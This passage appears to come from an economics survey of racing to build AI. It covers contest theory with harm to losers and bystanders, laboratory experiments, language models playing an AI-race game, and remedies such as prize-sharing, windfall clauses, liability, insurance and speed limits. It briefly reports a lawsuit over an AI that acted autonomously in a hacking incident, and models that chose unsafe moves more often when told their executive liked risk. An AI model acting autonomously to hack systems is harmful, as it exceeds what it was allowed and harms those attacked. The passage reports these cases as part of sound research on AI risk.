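With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then give up less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger is enough to make it worthwhile. This is an argument for funding safety research even if companies would race today.

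When the risk is 0.9 and g is 0.5, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. It is safe for a short time, then loses its lead and ends up in the same race as before. So one firm can't end a race by slowing down if its rival is determined to go on.

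If the rival will respond, the threat of a new race can hold both firms back. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and both race forever once either speeds up. As long as the risk never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. The firms then have no range like the one from 22.5 to 90 in the lottery contest, where both contestants want restraint but can't keep to it. In the lowest range of risk, the firms race because they prefer to. Outsiders may prefer pacing, but the firms have no disagreement that a treaty between them could resolve.

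Firms that would have slowed down from a safer starting point may also race on if the technology is already far beyond what safety research can handle. A long pause would then cost them too much profit and leave them in danger for too long.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm can speed up before its rival finds out, and it keeps the lead it gains. For intermediate risks, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. They suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track what companies are developing internally. This would benefit the companies too, because each could slow down without relying on the other's word that it was doing the same.

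### What contestants can lose and what they can see

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the harm and about what each side knows.

| Model | What a contestant loses in a disaster | What it knows about its rival | When restraint can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | A fixed amount, which may be many times the prize | Nothing before it chooses | When the harm is large compared with the prize |
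| Tan | A fixed amount, which may be many times the prize | That the rival will deploy if it doesn't | When prizes or penalties change, but not because the harm is large |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | All its future profits | When the rival has stopped, perhaps after a delay | When news is fast enough and rivals trust each other enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | All its future profits | How advanced the rival's technology is, perhaps after a delay | When the risk is high enough |

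A firm that can lose only its future profits treats human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. This is why the firms in *Racing to Ruin* may accept a 78 percent chance of disaster. Company bosses presumably also care about staying alive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which counted the losses to society would find pacing easier. None of the four models includes people outside the race. A 2023 *Time* article made a similar point about talk of an AI arms race. It argued that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might, so other people shouldn't leave the decision to them.

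Seeing what a rival is doing helps most when there is still time to respond. Tan expects the leading country to slow down and work on safety if inspectors confirm that its rival is years away from a working system. But if inspectors report that the leader is about to finish, the country behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything.

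## How people behave in contests with harm

Economists have tested some of these predictions by letting people play contests for money. Each player typically gets some tokens, decides how many to spend on winning a prize, and exchanges the rest for cash. People do spend more when a rival's victory would harm them, but they also tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount in contests without harm.

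### Overspending without any harm

Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, had 330 students at Florida State University play lottery contests in groups of six. In each round, every student got 800 tokens and could spend them on a chance of winning 500 more, worth $1.25. In the first ten rounds, winning harmed nobody. In equilibrium each player spends 69 tokens, but the students spent between 180 and 198 on average, depending on the set of groups. A typical group therefore spent more than 1,000 tokens on a prize of 500. Spending fell with practice but stayed well above the equilibrium.

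One explanation is that people enjoy winning. To measure this, Boosey and Brown ended their experiment with a contest for a prize of zero, and 22 percent of the students still spent tokens on it. Those who spent more than 100 tokens had spent 346 on average in the first ten rounds. But those who spent nothing had still averaged 175 in those rounds, two and a half times the equilibrium, so enjoyment of winning probably explains only part of the overspending.

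Another explanation is spite. *Spite vs. risk*, an auction experiment, found that spite explained overbidding better than a dislike of risk did. A spiteful player suffers when a rival wins, which raises the effective prize just as loser harm does. Some players may therefore suffer harm from a rival's win even in contests that experimenters designed to have none.

Some players may also misunderstand the game. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) compared the usual way of presenting a lottery contest with an ordinary raffle, in which players buy tickets. People in the raffle started with lower bids and moved faster towards the bids that would earn them the most. The result held on two continents.

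### When a victory harms every loser

In later rounds, Boosey and Brown made each victory harm or benefit the players linked to the winner in a network. In ten of the groups, every player was linked to every other. When the harm was 400 tokens, these groups were the basic case of loser harm, so players should act as if the prize were 900.

| Effect of losing | Equilibrium spending | Observed spending |
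|---|---|---|
| Lose 400 | 125 | 180 |
| None | 69 | 123 |
| Gain 400 | 14 | 54 |

The harm raised spending by 57 tokens, almost exactly the 56 that the theory predicts. But the students spent about 55 tokens more than predicted, with or without the harm. By the V + h formula, they behaved as if winning were worth nearly 400 tokens, or about $1, on top of the prize and the avoided harm.

In the contest with harm, students lost about 430 tokens each per round on average. They would have lost 250 each if all six had spent nothing and let the computer pick a winner at random.

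The theory was less accurate when the six players were in a circle and each victory harmed only the winner's two neighbours. It predicted that players would spend 92 tokens, but they spent 169, which was not significantly less than the 180 they spent when any rival could harm them. They seem to have reacted more to whether they could be harmed than to how many rivals could harm them. Boosey and Brown suggest that people enjoy winning more when losing might harm them.

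When neighbours in the circle benefited each other, the students rarely reached the equilibria in which only every second player competes. The three biggest spenders sat in alternate places in only 18 of 165 rounds, not much more often than by chance.

### When some players have more to fear

In a star network, the central player has five enemies and each outer player has only one, so the central player should spend much more.

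| If a linked player wins | Central player, equilibrium | Central player, observed | Each outer player, equilibrium | Each outer player, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 400 | 207 | 256 | 74 | 179 |
| No effect | 69 | 161 | 69 | 143 |
| Gain 400 | 0 | 72 | 80 | 126 |

With the harm, the central player's spending was not significantly above the equilibrium, but the outer players spent more than twice their equilibrium amount. As a result, the central player, whose victory does the most damage, had only about a 22 percent chance of winning at the spending levels Boosey and Brown observed, compared with 36 percent in equilibrium.

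Boosey and Brown think that some outer players cared about the group and wanted to prevent the one victory that would harm everybody else. The same concern could explain why central players kept competing when their victory would benefit all the others, even though they spend nothing in equilibrium. Ordinary overspending may also account for some of this.

Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, isolated the effect of caring who wins in another way. They matched three-player contests with harm to contests without harm that have the same equilibrium. In the earlier patent example, each firm would spend as much in a contest without harm if the patent were worth 133.3 to the two enemies, firms 1 and 3, and 100 to firm 2. Players who cared only about their average earnings would behave identically in both versions.

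Each of Kovenock and colleagues' contests had two players with high stakes and one with lower stakes. In the ordinary contests, the two high-stakes players spent more than the equilibrium amount, but they stayed close to it in the contests where it mattered to them which rival won. The third player overspent in both types. Total spending was above the equilibrium in the ordinary contests and not significantly different from it in the others.

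Perhaps people respond mainly to the prize itself. In the patent example, the prize is 133.3 in one version and 100 in the other, and a player has to work out that the harm from losing to an enemy makes up the difference. Whatever the reason, the players with less at stake overspent in both experiments. If firms behave the same way, the harmless firm 2 would win the patent more often than the 20 percent of the time the theory predicts.

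### Partners who rely on each other

Linster, Fullerton, McKee and Slate tested the opposite case, in which two of three rivals benefit from each other's success, in contests with students at the University of New Mexico. Linster, Slate and Waller summarise the results in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* and apply them to military contractors that bid in partnership. In each of two sessions, 18 students played 40 rounds in groups of three and got 50 units of play money per round. The partners shared more of each other's gains in the second session.

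| | Less sharing: equilibrium | Less sharing: observed | More sharing: equilibrium | More sharing: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners together | 43.4 | 41.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| All three players | 58.9 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 42.9 |

The players didn't overspend. One reason may be that they divided the prize in proportion to their spending, so nobody won or lost everything by luck. The theory was less accurate about how partners would split the spending. It predicted that the partner who valued the prize less would cut its share of the pair's spending from 41 to 10 percent, but that share fell only from 50 to 34 percent, so these partners free-rode less than predicted. Each degree of sharing was tested in only one session, though, so some of the difference may come from who happened to take part.

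Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*, also found incomplete free riding in auctions where two established bidders both suffer if a newcomer wins, like the firms that each hoped the other would buy a licence. When the price rose in public view, one established bidder often dropped out early and left the other to stop the newcomer, but not as often as the theory predicts. In sealed-bid auctions, where the established bidders couldn't see whether the other was still bidding, they bid more aggressively than the newcomer. All bidders bid more than in the same auction without harm.

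### All or nothing in all-pay auctions

In theory, players in an all-pay auction should choose their bids at random from a range. Klose ran such auctions among three equal players in *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities* and compared them with winner-pay auctions. A victory harmed other players in some auctions, benefited them in others, and did neither in the rest.

Average bids in the all-pay auctions were very close to the equilibrium when victories benefited others, but significantly above it in the other two cases. In theory, the two kinds of auction should have raised the same revenue, but they did not when victories harmed others. The theory's predictions were therefore less accurate when victories harmed others than when they benefited them.

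Even experienced players mostly bid either very little or a lot in all-pay auctions, instead of spreading their bids evenly. Klose finds that loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, explains this well. A middling bid is unattractive to a loss-averse player because it costs a fair amount and still often loses. In *Bimodal bidding in experimental all-pay auctions*, Ernst and Thöni (2013) found the same pattern in ordinary all-pay auctions with two and three bidders, so harm isn't the cause.

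### A race with safe and unsafe moves

None of these players could choose how careful to be. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people that choice. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the part of a company racing against one other company, with these rules:

- In every round, both players choose "safe", which moves them one step forward, or "unsafe", which moves them 1.5 steps.
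- If both choose safe, each earns 1 point that round. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ends with a probability of 20 percent, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they get 50 each.
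- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the players tie, each faces this risk separately.

Only the winner can suffer a setback, however recklessly either player behaved. The game therefore tests how people handle a risk to themselves, but in most of the models of AI races, an accident also hurts the rival.

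The table gives expected payoffs for a nine-round race, worked out from these rules, alongside what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do far better if they are always safe than if they are always unsafe. But a single unsafe move against a safe rival wins the race, and at a maximum risk of 90 percent it adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback. People made far more than one unsafe move, and a winner who was unsafe 56 percent of the time faced about an even chance of losing everything.

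In their planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent versions, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later. People played more recklessly in it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. People's choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how safely they played.

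The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival, so someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so about 70 percent of the time. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that one move caused the next, but it fits the idea that it is hard to stay cautious when a rival isn't.

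The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for the player's first move. After playing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again.

### Language models in the same race

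Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time.

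Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of unsafe play, 54 percent, was close to the human average, but half of its races fitted none of the common patterns of play. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high, so it responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Each model also tended to play much the same way every time, while people's rates of unsafe play covered almost the whole possible range.

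When Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive liked taking risks, the models made unsafe moves 51 to 98 percentage points more often than when they were given the most cautious description of the executive. An AI system's behaviour in such a race may therefore depend more on what its operator tells it than on any attitude to risk of its own.

It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its answers were correct 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when working out expected payoffs. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model has understood the consequences.

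Two of the models also played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither showed a steady trend. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the results don't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

### The missing bystanders

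According to the theory, harm to outsiders doesn't change how hard people compete unless they care about the victims. A direct test would compare two lottery contests that differ only in whether a passive person loses money whenever somebody wins. None of these experiments makes that comparison, lets a race end in a disaster that strikes both rivals, or lets players pay for precautions that protect someone else.

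*Damaging Conflict* tests a related prediction by comparing all-pay auctions with and without a negative externality that, in theory, shouldn't affect bids. Average bids didn't differ significantly, as expected if players ignore harm they can't avoid by bidding differently.

Some evidence suggests that contestants care about each other. Hart, Avrahami and Kareev (2016), in *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit*, had 108 students compete in pairs for a prize of 96 points, which went to whoever invested more. In some versions, each point the loser invested reduced the winner's prize by a quarter of a point. Students invested less in these versions, and Hart and colleagues conclude that the students didn't want to damage the other player's prize. But selfish players would also invest less, because their rival's investment shrinks the prize they hope to win.

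Players showed less restraint in *All-Pay Auctions with Negative Prize Externalities*, where each player's effort also reduced the prize for competitors. They invested more than the equilibrium amount and more than was best for the group. Neither experiment shows what people would do to a stranger who isn't competing with them.

Researchers could easily adapt the AI race game to test whether people take more care when someone else is at risk. In the adapted version, a setback would also take money from the loser, or from a third person who makes no moves.

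### Small prizes, students and loaded words

Experiments with a $1.25 prize may be a poor guide to a race for billions, especially on overspending. If the pleasure of winning is worth about $1, it nearly doubles the value of Boosey and Brown's prize but would hardly matter to a large company, unless the pleasure grows with the prize. The effect of harm should carry over better, because it comes from the difference between winning and losing, which remains when the sums are large. But laboratories cannot threaten players with bankruptcy or death, and people may react differently to those threats.

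Most of the players were students. The online participants in the AI race game came from about 46 countries and averaged 28 years old, but they weren't running companies either. Chief executives have more experience and better advice than students, and they spend other people's money.

The wording of the AI race game is a more specific problem. Players competed for "technological supremacy" and chose between moves labelled safe and unsafe. Some may have avoided the unsafe move because it sounded wrong, while others may have thought a race for supremacy called for it. Boosey and Brown avoided this problem by asking students to invest in a "project". Running the AI race game with its moves labelled A and B would show how much the wording affects players' choices.

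## Making contestants bear the harm they cause

In the speed model, contestants take too little care because hurrying takes some of the prize from a rival and because most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Remedies such as sharing the prize, taxing it, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, address the first cause by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Liability, insurance and taxes on risk address the second by making contestants pay for the harm. A government can also limit everyone's speed directly, or outsiders can pay contestants to slow down.

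The table compares the main remedies using the same made-up numbers as before. A safe win is worth 1, an accident harms each contestant by 1 and bystanders by 8, and z is 0.5. Payments for harm don't change the total because they go to the victims.

| Remedy | Speed | Chance of an accident | Expected payoff of each contestant | Total, including bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 11.1% | 0.073 | −0.745 |
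| Contestants split the prize equally | 0.132 | 4.6% | 0.104 | −0.156 |
| Winner pays for bystander harm, but only up to 2 | 0.117 | 3.7% | 0.066 | −0.090 |
| Winner pays for all bystander harm | 0.048 | 0.8% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| Winner pays for all bystander harm, and contestants split the prize | 0.025 | 0.2% | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Best speed for society | 0.042 | 0.6% | 0.063 | 0.077 |

### Sharing the prize

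If the contestants split the prize equally, each gets 0.5 from a safe win, whoever wins, and loses 1 in an accident, whoever causes it. Contestant 1 then expects

U₁ = ½ · [(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂))V − 2(s₁² + s₂²)D] / (z + s₁ + s₂)

Each contestant's payoff is now exactly half of the pair's combined payoff, so each wants the speed that is best for both, 0.132. Both gain from the arrangement and would have good reason to agree to it in advance. But they still ignore the harm to bystanders.

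A tax on the prize works less well at the same rate. If the government takes half of the prize, the speed is 0.160, because a contestant still gets nothing from its rival's success and so still wants to beat it. A tax of about 91 percent would lower the speed to 0.042, the best speed for society, but it would also leave each contestant with an expected payoff of almost zero, so firms may not invest at all.

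Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Tan's model of two countries that could each deploy AGI. In the earlier example, deploying costs 8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each country 100. By Tan's formula, guaranteeing the loser 42 percent of the prize would make both countries wait until deploying was worthwhile for the two together, just as a large enough liability would. If a catastrophe cost each country 1,000, the loser's share would have to be 49 percent.

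With an equal split, neither country would ever want to go first, since it would give up 8 for something it could get just by waiting. Tan argues that sharing too much is safer than sharing too little, because delay only postpones the benefits while a catastrophe may be final. That is reasonable if the danger is great, but delay also means that some people will die before they can benefit from a safe AI.

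### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020, when enormous profits from AI seemed remote. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams cut safety to win. The teams' enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's success seems to them compared with a disaster.

The winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. Let d measure how bad firms think these donations are compared with a disaster, so that d is 0 if they like the donations as much as keeping the money. The clause reduces the firms' effective enmity to

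e·(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

A loser now cares less about losing, because some of the money goes to the same causes whoever wins.

If two firms with an enmity of 0.5 know everything about each other and capability has an importance (µ) of 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent. If both firms pledge half of their profits to causes with a d of 0.25, the chance falls to 14 percent and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.65. If they pledge all of their profits, the chance falls to zero, and both firms are still better off than without a clause as long as d is below about 0.42.

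The pledges take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the extra safety while others give their profits away. Bova and colleagues also find that firms gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. Most firms would still want the clause once they know who is ahead. A leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway would not, because the clause would only cost it money.

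Bova and colleagues conclude that the pledges are credible, but they test them only for the period before somebody wins. After that, the clause has already had its effect on safety, and the winner would be better off keeping the money. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that such a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

The clause was also easier for firms to accept in 2020, because a firm that doesn't expect a windfall gives up little by pledging it. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company with such a plan would give up much more by making the pledge.

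### Charging for the harm

If the winner has to pay bystanders for everything they lose in an accident, B finally enters the contestants' payoffs. The first-order condition becomes

V − 2(V + D + B)s₁ = U₁

where U₁ now includes the expected payment. Each contestant chooses a speed of 0.048. This is slightly above 0.042 because a contestant still ignores what its speed does to its rival. If the winner also had to compensate its rival for an accident, the speed would be 0.044. The small gap that remains is due to the fight over the prize.

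Combining full liability with an equal split lowers the speed to 0.025, well below the best speed for society. A contestant that goes faster gets only half the gain from any extra safe win but bears all the harm from any extra accident. The contestants have only a 9 percent chance of producing anything, compared with 14 percent at society's best speed.

The solution is to split both the prize and the cost of the harm equally, for example through a fund that both contestants pay into. Each contestant then receives half of what society gains or loses, and so chooses 0.042. This goes against the usual principle that whoever does the damage should pay for it. But if contestants shared the cost and not the prize, they would take too many risks.

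Liability can also make society worse off if contestants are charged for harm but not rewarded for benefits to bystanders. Suppose a safe win is worth 4 to bystanders. The best speed for society is then 0.132, but full liability still holds contestants to 0.048. The total value is 0.69, slightly less than the 0.73 that society would get from an unregulated race. Liability alone therefore works well only when harm is the main effect on others that contestants would otherwise ignore.

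### When the winner can't pay

Full liability works only if the winner can pay for the harm. If the winner has only 2, a court can't collect more than that, so a contestant treats an accident as if it harmed bystanders by 2 instead of 8. Putting 2 in place of B in the condition gives a speed of 0.117. The contestants would choose the same speed if the harm were 800, because they would still lose only 2.

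The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. People whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful, even if the law makes them fully responsible. The problem is worst for the most harmful accidents.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests how large the bill for AI could be. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worthwhile. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. For about 340 million Americans, this adds up to $34 trillion.

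A company worth $2 trillion couldn't pay that. Charged at the same rate, it would owe its entire value if its AI had just a 1 in 1,700 chance of killing everyone in the country. (These figures make sense only for small risks, since few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death.)

Jones also works out how much a society should spend on making AI safer. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent. Across many combinations of assumptions, the average is more than 8 percent, though it is best to spend nothing in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

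None of this counts future generations. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid a 1 percent risk of doom. The weakest part of Jones's estimate is how much spending on safety reduces the risk, since nobody has much evidence on that. But nearly all the people whose lives he counts are bystanders, and the companies' choices reflect very little of what those people would pay for safety.

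### Paying before the disaster

Insurance can help when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the winner must buy cover for the full harm of 8 before it uses its technology, and the insurer can see how careful it has been. At a speed of 0.048, a fair premium is 8 × 0.048 = 0.38, which a winner with assets of 2 can afford. The premium rises with speed just as the expected bill would under full liability, so contestants choose 0.048. A government tax on risk at the same rate would have the same effect.

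Both work only if someone can measure the risk. If insurers can't tell careful firms from reckless ones, and so charge every winner the same premium, the speed rises to 0.082. The premium still makes winning less attractive, but a firm can no longer lower it by taking care. The insurer must also be able to pay, and no insurer could cover the losses if civilisation ended.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the potential catastrophe. The company would then have to pay before an actual catastrophe left it without money or left no courts to enforce the payment.

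In the speed model, a winner with assets of 2 leaves 6 of the bystander harm unpaid. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are five near misses, which do little damage themselves but come from the same carelessness. Charging 6/5 = 1.2 for each near miss covers the unpaid 6, and contestants choose 0.048, as they would if they could pay for all the harm. If there were only two near misses for every catastrophe, the charge would have to be 3 each, more than the winner has. Charging for near misses also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

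Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit money before deploying AGI. A developer would lose its deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover the full harm of global ruin, but a smaller sum still helps. In his model, using the same example as before, a country wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds 10. If it stood to forfeit 50 for an unsafe deployment, the prize would have to exceed 22.5. Tan recognises that a developer might still give up its deposit if it believed that the winner would dominate the world.

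Existing law leaves much about AI developers' liability unsettled. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of unpredictable legal claims and uncertainty about which laws apply to chatbot harms. OpenAI faces a class action over a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously. If courts agree, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent such incidents. That would make a catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions prevent both.

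### Limiting everyone's speed

A government that knew the right speed could order both contestants to keep to 0.042. Each contestant's expected payoff would fall only from 0.073 to 0.063, while the expected loss to bystanders would fall from 0.89 to 0.05. Outsiders could compensate both contestants with about 0.02 in total, much as the United States and Russia paid Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons.

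The difficulty is that outsiders would have to make sure a contestant who took their money actually slowed down. If one contestant keeps to 0.042, the other does best at 0.210, which raises its payoff to 0.160 and lowers the careful contestant's to −0.008. The chance of an accident is then 6.1 percent, compared with 11.1 percent in the race and 0.6 percent if both comply.

Paying one contestant to quit would work only slightly better. The other would slow down from 0.232 to 0.207, and the chance of an accident would again be 6.1 percent. The quitter would want at least 0.134, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still face the risk of an accident. That payment would be worthwhile because it would save bystanders about 0.41, but it is more than six times what it would cost to compensate both contestants for obeying a common limit.

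### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan uses a more detailed model to estimate how much a common limit would slow down three AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to put into research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

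Delay helps because it gives safety research time to make every later model less dangerous, but it also means companies run each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would only increase the risk.

A catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all three hope to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize worth half the industry's total value at the end. Gan applies Hirshleifer's difference rule to the companies' finishing dates, so a company that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

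Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The hazard summed over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent.

When would a company accept one more month of delay?

- Waiting a month for its payoff costs it 0.25 percent of that payoff.
- Its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent.
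- By slowing down alone, it achieves only a third of the reduction in hazard that all three would achieve together.

So a company slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. If the three companies decided together, they would count the whole reduction, and one of them would still win the prize. They would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, which is 1/33 as large.

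The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause of the race. The contest is the part of the race caused by the prize, and the hazard externality is the part caused by each company ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others.

| | Reduction in H needed for a month's delay | Computing power put into research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
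| Race without the hazard externality | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.)

The common rule amounts to an almost complete halt. Gan assumes that companies' computing power doubles every six months, so it grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months and they still finish within six years. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

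### How much each cause explains

A common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, so removing the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the reduction. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

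The order in which Gan removes the two causes matters because they multiply each other, and neither alone would produce anything like the full race. A company that counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down needs three times as much reason to do it, which also triples the effect of the prize. Gan therefore attributes the joint effect to whichever cause is removed first.

The share of the gap that the contest explains also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that share is 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent when he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. Remedies that charge for harm would then become more effective relative to remedies that share the prize.

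More companies usually make the race faster. Two companies would put 11 percent of their computing power into research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would put in the maximum of 95 percent, with an 81 percent chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given research share. If each additional company instead adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he tests.

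### Restraint by one company, and publishing everything

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the fall if all three were bound by the rule. A milder limit of 10 percent lowers the chance to 68 percent if one company adopts it and to 52 percent if all three do, so one company acting alone achieves about 30 percent of the full reduction.

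In Gan's model, when one company holds back a little, the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with what every survivor gets anyway, and speed up if it is small. A joint pledge to go slowly wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

Gan finds that publishing could achieve as much as a common rule. If every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, none can get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry for the prize. Each company's research also advances all three, so a company considering more research faces the whole increase in danger along with its share of the benefit. The companies then choose the same slower pace that the common rule would impose.

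This is an unusual argument for openness, since people more often worry that publishing speeds up AI development. It works only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes late gets a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Foreign companies could use the findings too, which the model leaves out. Gan also assumes the main danger is AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If criminals or terrorists are a greater danger, publishing everything could make things worse.

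### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it. According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

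Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. The text suggests that governments might later turn the four layers into law, but such a law wouldn't slow the race either, since the layers don't cover speed.

The accord could still make AI safer if the audits lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The companies offset part of this gain by putting 75 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4 percent.

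Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would speed up, as drivers with better brakes sometimes do, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, or whether a damning report would embarrass a company into stopping. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, which makes embarrassment less likely.

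A common rule on speed would face a legal problem that the accord mostly avoids. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, even if they do it for safety. American authorities judge some joint research and standard-setting by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks rules on the pace of research deserve different treatment from agreements on prices. The companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards may also raise antitrust concerns. A government limit would be legally safer for the companies than one they agreed on themselves.

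### Where the estimates fail

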